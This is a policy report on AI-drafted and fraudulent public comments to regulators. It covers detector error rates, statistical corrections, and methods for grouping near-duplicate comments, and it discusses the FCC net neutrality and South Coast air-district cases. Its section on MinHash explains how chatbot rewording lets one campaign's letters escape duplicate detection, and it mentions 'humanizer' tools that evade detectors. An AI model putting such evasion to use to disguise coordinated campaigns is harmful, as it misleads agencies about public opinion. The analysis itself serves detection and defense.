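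*AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, by the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, examines 144 comments from two technical FCC proceedings, one about replacing old telephone networks and the other about satellite licensing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 contained some text that looked like AI writing.

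One of the 11 came from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. Pangram scores overlapping passages separately, and it gave low scores to the opening sections on foreign ownership and licensing milestones. Several later sections scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals on reporting satellite positions reached 79%. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the parts that required knowledge of the company and used AI for the more routine ones. The scores fit that explanation but can't confirm it, since formulaic prose written by a lawyer might also score higher.

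The highest published figure comes from Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, ran the detector on 707 comments about student aid that the Department of Education had collected in 2025, and it flagged 215 of them, or 30.41%. Lambert is the company's director of marketing and sales, and urges regulators in the article to adopt detection tools such as Originality.ai's. The figure may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to examine the company's method closely.

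Lambert started with 1,124 comments and dropped the 417 that had fewer than 100 words. The AI-drafted share of the whole docket would be 19% if none of the dropped comments were AI-drafted and 56% if all of them were. The cutoff may also have removed many campaign letters, which are often short. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on federal AI proposals, excluded 2,024 form comments because they were under two pages, and half of those had 113 words or fewer.

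Lambert also found that 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility and only 13% mentioned loan forgiveness, and concludes that AI comments were concentrated on the most important topics. But Lambert does not give these percentages for comments that the detector classed as human, and most of those may have mentioned eligibility too. Lambert also identified topics by keyword search, and the flagged comments were longer (250 words on average, compared with 185), which gave them more chances to contain a keyword.

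The two studies could both be roughly right. Trade groups and companies with lawyers wrote most of the FCC comments, while an open call about student aid attracts more people who have never written to an agency and may want help. The studies also counted different things. The Technology Policy Institute's 2 in 144 covers only comments that Pangram classified as entirely AI-written, and the figure rises to 9% if every comment with some sign of AI is included. Lambert's "likely AI" category may include human drafts that an AI assistant polished.

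As of early December 2026, no independent researcher appears to have published an estimate for a docket with tens of thousands of comments. The Technology Policy Institute warns that AI is more likely to flood those dockets than the ones the institute tested.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Detectors make two kinds of errors, so the share of comments they flag is not the share that AI wrote. The detection rate *d* is the share of AI-drafted comments that the detector flags. The false-positive rate *q* is the share of human comments that it flags by mistake. If the true share of AI-drafted comments is *p*, the flagged share *f* is the sum of correct and mistaken flags:

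$$f = pd + (1-p)q$$

Solving for the true share gives:

$$p=\frac{f-q}{d-q}$$

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a docket, catches 90% of AI-drafted comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The true share of AI-drafted comments is then (12 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 11.4%. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human comments, the share is (12 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 8.2%. The table shows the effect of different false-positive rates in a docket of 1,000 comments, 120 of them flagged.

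| False-positive rate | True AI-drafted share | Human comments among the 120 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 0 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 18 |
| 5% | 8.2% | 46 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 98 |

An error of a few points in the false-positive rate moderately changes the estimate for the docket, but it has a much larger effect on the chance that a particular flagged comment came from a human. At a false-positive rate of 5%, more than a third of the flags are wrong. The problem is worse when AI use is rare, because almost all the comments are human and even a low false-positive rate produces many mistaken flags. If the assumed rate is higher than the share of comments flagged, the formula gives a negative estimate, which means the rate is too high for that docket or chance has distorted a small sample.

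The best independent measurements of these rates come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, novels and product reviews, and on matching passages by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% of human text in every category and missed at most 2% of AI text. Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.2% of human text and missed up to 4.5% of AI text. An open-source detector was unusable because it flagged 31% to 78% of human passages.

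Correcting for the worst of those rates for Originality.ai lowers the AI share of the student-aid comments only from the 30.41% that Lambert reported to 30.2%. Lowering it to 9%, the share of FCC comments with any sign of AI, would require a false-positive rate of about 24%, eleven times the highest that Jabarian and Imas measured for the detector. Detector error alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

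Real error rates may still be higher than these. Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each category, which they could do only because they knew which texts were AI-written. An agency doesn't know this about the comments it receives. For Pangram, the best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. The researchers did not test public comments, and newer models have since replaced the four they used. They also expect people to try to avoid detection, for example with "humanizer" tools that reword AI text, so they recommend regular audits.

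An agency can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own older comments. Almost nobody used chatbots to write comments before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so nearly every flag on an earlier docket is a mistake. The rate varies with the type of text. In Pew Research Center data, an open version of the AI detector Pangram flagged 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021 but only 0.41% of .gov pages. The older comments should therefore resemble the new ones in length and subject, and come from similar people. The detection rate is harder to measure because the agency has to guess which assistants people use and how heavily they edit the result.

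### Estimating a whole collection

Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a whole collection from its vocabulary, without judging each comment. Suppose that "underscore" appears in 1% of sentences in old comments and in 6% of sentences that AI assistants write. If it appears in 2% of sentences in a new docket, the estimated share of AI-written sentences is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. This is the same formula as before, with a word in place of a detector's flag. In practice, researchers combine many words so that an odd result for one matters less.

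Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied a collection-level method to 687,241 consumer complaints, as well as press releases and job postings. They estimate that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in complaints about financial services was AI-assisted. Complaints resemble public comments more than essays or web pages do, since ordinary people write them to get an institution to act. A large AI-drafted share in a docket full of individual commenters would therefore not be surprising.

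The 18% estimate is now two years old. Growth had leveled off by 2024, and the researchers could not tell whether that was because most people who wanted to use AI already did or because text from newer models was harder to recognize. Pew's data on web pages suggest that use has kept growing. The share of .com pages with significant signs of AI doubled from 4.7% in July 2024 to 9.4% in January 2026.

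Two other studies show how to check such estimates. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which examined federal court complaints by people without lawyers, set its threshold using complaints from before public chatbots and counted only the increase above that baseline. The net increase was 13.9% among freely written complaints and 4.3% among those on standard forms, which contain less prose to analyze. The study treats the result as a proxy for AI use, not as proof that any one person used it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared text-based estimates with researchers' own reports. Around 10% of papers published in 2024 showed signs of AI, and in a survey early that year 9% of researchers reported often using it for writing tasks. The agreement is reassuring, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

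The accuracy of collection-level estimates depends on how similar the old and new texts are apart from AI use. If a rule attracts many more lawyers than earlier ones did, the resulting change in vocabulary could look like AI use. People may also pick up words from chatbots and use them in their own writing. These estimates measure the share of text written with AI, so the same figure could come from a fifth of commenters using AI for everything or from all of them using it for a fifth of their sentences.

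### What a flag means for the commenter

Detectors' mistakes affect some commenters more than others. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 2% of short product and restaurant reviews as AI-written, but at most 0.3% of longer passages. In a docket, short comments tend to come from individuals and long ones from organizations with lawyers. At a 2% false-positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 3,300 comments in a docket of 164,000 written entirely by humans, and most of those comments would be from private citizens.

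A detector can also correctly identify AI wording in a comment whose content came from the writer. Jabarian and Imas note that a non-native speaker may ask a model to rephrase their own draft, or a writer may use it only to correct grammar. They recommend that anyone who wants to allow such help set a strict limit on false positives, even though more text written entirely by AI will then go undetected. If the resident by the railway types her account of the flooded crossing and asks an assistant to tidy it, her letter may be the most useful in the docket and still be flagged.

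These errors matter more if agencies act on individual flags. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have generated, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Slides published by the State of Oklahoma warn that such filters may remove legitimate comments and that their legality is untested. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, defends using detectors to estimate trends across large groups of texts but objects to publishing named people's work with an "AI-generated" label. That distinction makes sense because an analyst can subtract the expected number of mistakes from a total but can't tell which flagged comments are mistakes.

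Even a perfect AI detector would not identify fraud, because people can deceive an agency about who sent a comment, or whom it represents, without using a chatbot. Someone can falsely claim to represent 656,571 people by typing that number into a form, and the millions of false filings in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding came five years before ChatGPT. Many people also use AI for ordinary reasons, such as making drafting easier, as participants told Arsenault and Kreps. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) acknowledged that generative AI might help newcomers draft comments, but raised concerns about the effects of receiving such comments in great numbers. The Technology Policy Institute's own post carries a notice that Claude wrote all of it from a researcher's prompts.

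Officials who suspect coordination can search the comments for shared language. Hill (2026) did this in *Inside 8,719 Public Comments on Do No Harm*, which covers a Department of Education rule that ties federal student aid to graduates' earnings. Hill, a higher-education analyst who had also filed a comment on the rule, searched for nine policy terms and treated any comment with two or more as almost certainly based on a shared template or briefing. Only 1.8% of comments from students and other citizens met that test, versus 6.7% from career-school operators. The test is weaker than Hill suggests, because several of the terms, including "earnings premium" and "gainful employment", are part of the regulatory vocabulary. A citizen who had read the proposal closely, or had pasted it into an AI assistant, could easily use two of them without hearing from a campaign.

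## Grouping duplicate and near-duplicate comments

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported more than four million comments on its 2014 proposal to cut greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. At one minute per comment, one official would need about 32 working years to read them all. In dockets that large, most comments are usually copies of a few campaign letters, and the agency must respond to an argument in the same way however many times it receives it. Staff therefore group the copies, read one from each group and record the group's size.

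AI assistants make agencies more likely to miss duplicates when a chatbot rewords one campaign's letter for each supporter, and more likely to group unrelated comments by mistake when chatbots write similar letters for strangers.

### What agencies do with copies

For its 2019 report *Federal Rulemaking*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined ten agencies that receive many comments. It defined duplicates as comments with identical or nearly identical text but different sender details. Some agencies posted every copy. Others kept some copies elsewhere, for example in an email archive, and one posted a single example with the total number received. Practice varied even within a single agency. GAO warned that the public could draw wrong conclusions about how many people had commented.

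A second report, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), led agencies to explain their practices online. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services tells commenters that it posts comments even if they are identical to others. The Employee Benefits Security Administration, part of the Labor Department, may post one example with a tally of similar comments. EPA and the Bureau of Land Management also explained online how they post duplicates. According to GAO's summaries, these pages explain which copies the public can see, but not how similar two comments must be to count as copies.

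If an agency posts only one example from each group of duplicates, mistaking the letter about the flooded crossing for a copy also keeps journalists, courts and other residents from finding it in the docket.

### Measuring shared wording

Exact copies are easy to find. Software ignores capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces, then looks for texts that match completely. Finding near-duplicates requires measuring how much two texts share, and researchers who work with large dockets often use the MinHash method. Broder described the idea behind it in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) and used it to group more than 30 million web pages.

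The software first cuts each text into overlapping runs of words. With runs of three words, "the crossing floods every spring" becomes "the crossing floods", "crossing floods every" and "floods every spring". If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two letters, the shared fraction *J* is the number of runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

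Two identical letters have a *J* of 1, and two letters with no run in common have a *J* of 0. If each run is a single word, a letter and a scrambled copy of it also have a *J* of 1. Long runs make *J* sensitive to small edits, because changing one word alters every run that contains it.

Computing *J* for every pair of comments takes too long in a large docket. A docket of one million comments has about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days to compare at a million comparisons a second (Leskovec 2025, in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets). At that speed, the 25 million comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding would take about ten years.

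MinHash avoids this by replacing each letter with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every run of words a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same run, and the software keeps only the smallest number in each letter. Every run that appears in either of two letters is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the letters' smallest numbers match only if that run appears in both. The chance of a match is therefore *J*. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each letter a list of 100 numbers, and the proportion of positions where two letters' lists match estimates *J*, usually to within about 0.05.

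The software then has to choose which pairs to compare. In Leskovec's example, it divides each list of 100 numbers into 20 bands of five, and compares two letters only if they agree on all five numbers in at least one band. The chance that they agree on a given band is *J*⁵, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in every band is (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰. The chance of catching the pair is what remains:

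$$P(\text{caught})=1-(1-J^5)^{20}$$

The table gives this chance for several values of *J*, along with the chance if the software divides the same 100 numbers into 10 bands of 10.

| Shared fraction *J* | Caught with 20 bands of 5 | Caught with 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 98.6% |

Longer bands save computing time because fewer unrelated pairs get through, but they also miss many real near-duplicates. Shorter bands are usually safer. The software can calculate the actual overlap of each pair it catches and discard those below the agency's threshold, so an unrelated pair adds only a little computing time. Later steps can't recover a pair that the bands missed, although in a large campaign the same letter has many other chances to match.

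### A light edit and a rewording

This method works well on traditional form letters. Suppose a campaign's letter has 200 words, and so 198 runs of three words. If a supporter changes five words in different places, each change replaces three runs, so the two versions share 183 of 213 runs, for a *J* of 0.86. If the supporter also adds a 20-word opening, *J* falls to 0.79, but the software still catches the pair 99.9% of the time.

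Suppose instead that the resident by the railway pastes in the campaign's letter and adds 200 words of her own about the flooded crossing. *J* is now about 0.5, which is below most thresholds, so staff would probably treat her letter as separate and read it. For cases like this one, Broder also defined containment, the proportion of one text's runs that appear in the other. The campaign's letter is 100% contained in hers, so an official who checks both measures can see that she copied a form letter and added to it.

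Rewording by an AI assistant defeats the method. Compare these two sentences, which make the same claim:

- The railroad has not trained local firefighters to handle a leak of liquefied natural gas.
- Local fire departments have received no training from the railroad on responding to a liquefied natural gas leak.

The two passages have 28 different three-word runs between them and share only one, "liquefied natural gas". If two whole letters overlapped that little, the chance of detecting them as duplicates would be about one in a million. An organizer who has a chatbot rewrite the letter for each of six thousand supporters would therefore produce six thousand undetected duplicates.

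Two AI-drafted letters can also look very much alike to a reader while sharing little wording. *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) includes letters ChatGPT wrote for and against a Labor Department proposal on independent contractors. Both begin "As a concerned member of the public", start their last three paragraphs with "Furthermore", "Additionally" and "Overall", and end by urging the department to act. They share only 39 of their 322 three-word runs, or 12%, and nine of the 39 come from the rule's title. The software would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of comparing these letters.

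Campaigns were varying their letters before chatbots. Spangher and colleagues, who used MinHash to build their DOCKET collection, note that advocacy groups increasingly use software that reorders sentences or swaps in synonyms. They warn that their collection therefore overstates the number of distinct comments and understates the size of campaigns. They consider reliably detecting deeper rewording an open research problem. After the 2017 net neutrality proceeding, the Technology Policy Institute predicted that the next controversial issue would bring mass submissions "designed to look like unique letters".

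One advantage of low overlap is that software comparing wording should rarely merge comments from residents who each asked an assistant for help, unless both their requests and the text they received were almost the same.

### Grouping by meaning

Embeddings can detect rewordings. Software usually compares two letters' embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the letters are unrelated. The two sentences about firefighters would have a high similarity because they mean the same thing.

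Sentences by two residents who have never met but are both worried about firefighters would have similar embeddings. That similarity doesn't show whether letters came from one organizer, one assistant or one widely held opinion. Embeddings may also place opposing letters close together if they share a subject and structure, as ChatGPT's letters to the Labor Department do. An agency that grouped opposing letters together would lose track of which side each writer took.

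A strict similarity threshold reduces wrong merges but misses many reworded letters. In *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of copied posts on X in India, researchers first tried clustering methods that set no maximum distance between posts, and these grouped posts that had similar meanings but were not copies. Setting a fixed maximum distance produced groups of almost identical text, with an average similarity of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.91. The researchers wanted copies, but an agency looking for reworded letters would have to accept lower similarities, where independent letters also appear.

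### Both errors in one docket

A small invented docket shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. It contains eight letters about the gas trains. A campaign organized the first four, and four people wrote the others independently, so the docket has five separate sources.

| Letter | Origin | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Campaign's original text | Letter 2 (0.98) |
| 2 | Campaign's text with the town's name changed | Letter 1 (0.98) |
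| 3 | Campaign's text, reworded by AI | Letter 1 (0.88) |
| 4 | Campaign's text, heavily reworded by AI | Letter 1 (0.81) |
| 5 | Resident using an AI assistant | Letter 6 (0.90) |
| 6 | Resident using the same assistant | Letter 5 (0.90) |
| 7 | Resident using the same assistant, who mentions the flooded crossing | Letter 6 (0.83) |
| 8 | Train driver writing without AI | None above 0.60 |

Letters 3 and 5 also have a similarity of 0.78, and no other pairing of a campaign letter with a resident's letter reaches 0.75. The software joins any two letters whose similarity reaches the threshold and puts letters that share a match in the same group.

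| Threshold | Groups | Missed duplicates | Wrong merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7: letters 1–2 together, the rest alone | Letters 3 and 4 | None |
| 0.85 | 5: letters 1–3, letters 5–6, the rest alone | Letter 4 | Letters 5 and 6 |
| 0.80 | 3: letters 1–4, letters 5–7, letter 8 | None | Letters 5, 6 and 7 |
| 0.75 | 2: letters 1–7, letter 8 | None | The campaign and three residents |

No similarity threshold groups every letter correctly, because the residents' letters 5 and 6 are more alike than the campaign's letters 1 and 4. A threshold of 0.85 gives the correct number of sources, five, but only because one missed duplicate and one wrong merge cancel out, so an agency that checked only the total would not notice either error.

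When the purpose is to find information, wrongly merging letters is worse than wrongly separating them. At a threshold of 0.95, staff read two extra letters and may mistake one campaign for three separate sources. At 0.80, they may read letter 5 as the example for its group and never learn about the flooded crossing in letter 7.

The result at 0.75 comes from chaining. Letter 3 is close to letter 5, so the software puts the whole campaign in the same group as the residents, even though most of these letters are not close to each other. Broder noted that resemblance does not carry over from one pair to the next, since each draft of a paper may be roughly the same as the one before while the hundredth is quite unlike the first. Comparing each new letter only with a representative of each group stops long chains, but the groups may then depend on which letter the software processed first.

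### When every letter becomes more alike

A similarity threshold that worked on older dockets may fail once many people use AI assistants. Suppose the pairwise similarities among the six thousand residents' letters follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the agency groups letters at 0.92 or above. About 570 of the 18 million pairs would reach the threshold, so most letters would not be grouped with any other.

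On Change.org, access to an AI writing tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056. If the residents' average rose by the same amount, about 8,700 pairs would reach the threshold, 15 times as many as before. Each letter would then match about three others on average. If those matches were random, chaining would put about 93% of the letters in one group, which would look like a campaign of more than 5,500 people.

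The example is only illustrative. Real similarities don't follow a bell curve exactly, matches tend to cluster by subject, and comments on one rule may not change as much as petitions on unrelated causes. But a threshold for duplicates has to be set far above the average similarity so that few unrelated pairs exceed it, and a small rise in the average can multiply the number that do. The agency would then see more and larger "campaigns" that no one organized.

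### Results on real dockets

Spangher and colleagues ran MinHash on 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov and got 7.94 million groups, which cut the number of texts to read by about a quarter. Of these groups, 98.7% contained a single comment, but 424 groups of more than a thousand comments each accounted for 20.3% of all the comments. In describing their method, they say they tuned the threshold to catch ordinary form letters, but they don't give its value.

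Other researchers have used different rules to group comments. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of 6,513 comments to EPA, counted two comments as near-duplicates if they shared at least 70% of their three-word sequences. About 34% of the comments fell into groups of two or more, and the largest group had 608. *When Models Disagree* (2026) grouped 1,260 comments to the Food and Nutrition Service by their first 500 characters and kept one from each group. The 1,260 comments included 475 near-duplicates of nine campaign templates.

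Matching comments by their opening text is quick, but it fails when a supporter personalizes a form letter. The software misses the duplicate if she replaces the first line, and if she adds her own story at the end, it treats her letter as a copy and discards the story. That may not matter for a research sample, but an agency using the same method could discard useful information.

Counts of unique comments can vary widely by analyst, as they did in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% of the 22 million comments, or about 1.3 million, had unique text, according to Brookings. Ryan Singel, a Stanford fellow, counted about 800,000 unique comments, as Vice reported. The data scientist Jeff Kao classed more than 17 million as duplicates or close parallels, according to Fortune (2017), which leaves roughly five million. They probably differed in what they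 counted as a copy and in which comments they included. Their counts don't identify comments filed under false identities.

Accuracy is harder to measure than group size because someone has to know which texts belong together. In *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (2006), Henzinger tested two standard methods, one based on Broder's, on 1.6 billion web pages. Both were precise when the two pages came from different sites, but neither worked well on pages from the same site. Pages on one site tend to share menus and standard text, much as comments in one docket share the rule's title, its defined terms and passages from the proposal. This suggests that duplicates are hard to find in a docket even when no one has used AI.

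### Matching comments to the agency's answers

The 2017 proceeding is also a rare chance to test whether software can connect comments to an agency's responses. Agencies usually answer commenters by issue, but the FCC cited individual filings in its final order. Cassandra Handan-Nader used those citations in *Do Fake Online Comments Pose a Threat to Regulatory Policymaking?* (2023) and published the data and notes on the method as *fcc-comments* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets.

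Handan-Nader started with nearly 24 million submissions and the 1,186 footnotes in which the FCC cited them. A program extracted 1,886 separate citations from the footnotes. In a random sample of paragraphs, it found 98% of the citations. Each citation gave a name, such as Verizon, and sometimes a page number. Handan-Nader looked for documents from that filer that were long enough to contain the cited page, then checked the ambiguous cases by hand. This identified the cited document for all but three citations. If a filer had submitted the same document several times, every version counted as cited.

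Handan-Nader also labeled a text as a mass comment if individuals had submitted at least ten identical or nearly identical copies. According to the notes, no reliable method separates mass comments that people approved from those sent in their names without their knowledge.

Spangher and colleagues used about 1,200 of Handan-Nader's matches between comments and responses to test their own software, which looks for similar meaning and does not rely on citations. It recovered 88% of them and found 9.2 times as many further links, which the researchers attribute partly to passages where the FCC answered "many commenters" without naming any. The 88% recovery rate is good, but the test mostly covers the kind of filing the FCC chose to cite, often from a company or an organized group, so it is much weaker evidence of how well the software would match a resident's half-page letter.

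Their tests across other agencies are a better guide to how far to trust embeddings. They scored the software's matches with F1, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its matches that are true, and equals 1 if it makes no mistakes. Embeddings alone scored 0.49, so an agency that groups comments this way should expect many mistakes. Adding a second model, which reads both texts of a pair together, raised the score to 0.69. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 at four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, but were below 0.1 at six others, where there were too few true matches for a reliable test. A language model supplied the correct answers for this test, and a stronger model agreed with it on 92.9% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers therefore sent every plausible pair to a language model for a final decision.

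None of these tests measured errors on AI-drafted comments. The net neutrality proceeding predates ChatGPT, and the DOCKET software does not flag comments that AI may have written. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test on a docket where researchers knew which AI-drafted letters came from one campaign and which came from separate people.

An agency could run such a test itself by adding two sets of letters to an old docket: a hundred AI rewordings of one template, and a hundred letters that volunteers wrote with the assistants they normally use. Staff could then count how many of the rewordings the software missed and how many of the volunteers' letters it grouped together. Using real volunteers would be important because one employee's invented prompts would probably be more alike than those of a hundred strangers.

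### Checks on the groups

Until such tests exist, it is safest to use the two methods for different jobs. Staff can reasonably set aside letters that share nearly all their wording, after checking for added text. They can use embeddings to arrange the remaining letters so that similar ones appear together, which makes reading faster without removing anyone's letter. Similarity scores can't determine how much weight a group should get.

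Staff should read a random sample from every large group. If a tenth of the letters in a group don't belong there, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. Pairs just above and below the threshold are also worth reading, since mistakes are most likely there.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare information. If one letter in six thousand mentions the flooded crossing, a sample of 50 will include it less than 1% of the time. To find it, staff have to keep the distinct claims from every letter in a group, including the letters they don't read in full. They could start by removing duplicates sentence by sentence, as *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) did. It dropped a sentence only if it was at least 95% similar to another, and kept about 1.8 million sentences from 2,095 dockets. Applied to the residents' letters, this method would remove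 the repeated sentences and keep the one about the crossing. It would also keep every AI rewording of the firefighter sentence, so staff would still need to group the remaining claims by meaning. A wrong merge at that stage would affect only one sentence, and the rest of the letter would remain available.

Agencies should also publish the threshold, the measure they used, the rule for joining letters into groups and the size of each group. A total such as "6,000 comments in 40 groups" means little without these details. Reporting the number of groups at a stricter and a looser threshold would show how much the total depends on the threshold. If the agency lists the comments in each group, the resident can check whether it treated her letter as a copy and object if it did.

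## Checking who sent the comments

After grouping similar letters, an agency may want to know why they are similar. Strangers rarely choose the same sentences by chance, so before chatbots, repeated wording usually meant that one source had supplied the text. Often an advocacy group had written a letter for its members to sign. Sometimes a contractor had submitted letters under people's names without their consent, and those letters look the same as the ones people chose to sign.

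In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed federal rule on 401(k) retirement accounts. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), the comments appeared to follow five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative denied sending the comment. More than two dozen firms and groups that backed the rule said they didn't know who had organized the comments. The uniform text made the reporters suspicious, but they learned that some comments were false only by contacting the people named or their relatives.

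Who wrote a comment, whether the person named on it agreed to send it, and whether a language model produced the wording are separate questions.

| Comment | Who composed the text | Did the person named agree? | Did AI write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter that a supporter signs | Campaign | Yes | No |
| Letter from the resident by the railway | AI assistant, at her request | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign letter reworded for each supporter | Campaign and AI | Yes | Yes |
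| Form letter filed under a stolen name | Campaign | No | No |
| Reworded letter filed under a stolen name | Campaign and AI | No | Yes |

Only the last two are falsely attributed, and screening for AI would miss one of them. If the name is invented, there is also no real person who could have agreed to the comment.

### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented case is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding, which led to the repeal of the net neutrality rules. In a 2021 report, *How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*, the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

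About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded through a nonprofit, Broadband for America. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers, to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes and ask them to join. But nearly all of the companies "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Many comments carried the real names and addresses of people who knew nothing about them. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment.

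Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality. One California college student filed about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* reports that the student used software to file them under computer-generated names and addresses.

Asking the people named would have exposed many of the industry's comments, because those people existed and could deny sending them. The student's commenters were invented, so letters to them would have gone unanswered or come back undelivered. An agency that counted only explicit denials would have missed the student's comments.

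The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says regulators uncovered more than a million comments from bots only because hundreds of thousands were "uncannily similar". Farrell and Schneier likewise argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that the scheme was discovered because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could make the next one harder to spot.

Proving fraud took much longer. By November 2017, Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, had been investigating for six months and had received no answer to several requests to the FCC. He then published a website where people could search the comments for their own names and report misuse (Pullen, 2017). The Attorney General's report appeared more than three years after the FCC had repealed the rules. BuzzFeed News had reached similar findings in its own 2019 investigation (*A New Report Details A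 "Secret Campaign"*).

Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The attorney general's investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. More companies paid fines in 2023, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) called far too small. An industry that pays contractors by the number of signatures and doesn't check the signatures can therefore fund false comments without knowing it.

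### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules, 1111 and 1121, that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for electric models, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, which the board rejected 7–5 in June.

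Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, took credit for the emails. The firm's clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had used its database to contact more than half a million people in the region.

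Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two features of the emails troubled agency staff. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither feature proves fraud, because a careless template could explain the misplaced thanks, and a company might use one address to send letters for people who had agreed to them.

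Staff therefore contacted 172 of the people named. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent the letters, and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three out of five, or 60%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of false emails among all 20,000. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of the senders, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were almost certainly not a random sample, because 167 people never answered, and real and false senders may have had different reasons for not answering.

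People who learn that someone has used their name may be especially keen to reply. If they were about 13 times as likely to reply as genuine senders, three in five replies would typically be denials even if only 10% of the emails were false. The bias could also run the other way, because messages to invented addresses reach nobody. If genuine senders were six times as likely to reply, three in five replies would typically be denials when 90% of the emails were false.

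Three people in the sample denied knowing about letters sent in their names. If staff chose the 172 at random, three denials imply that at least about 70 of the 20,000 emails would draw the same denial. A few people may have agreed through an online form and forgotten, so a denial is not conclusive. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, makes that claim in its headline, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts his denial. By June 2026, Planning Magazine was reporting that many people believed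 large language models and AI agents had affected the vote. The three denials would be just as serious if a person had written every email.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. The agency usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, and insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One member who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Klink, a consultant who benefits from such claims, said the emails had made a massive difference.

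The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, found that gas company employees had asked local officials to testify and had supplied talking points and a sample letter. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalized gas appliances. About 250 people attended the June meeting in person or online. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided the vote, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the other pressure.

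### Other cases and their investigations

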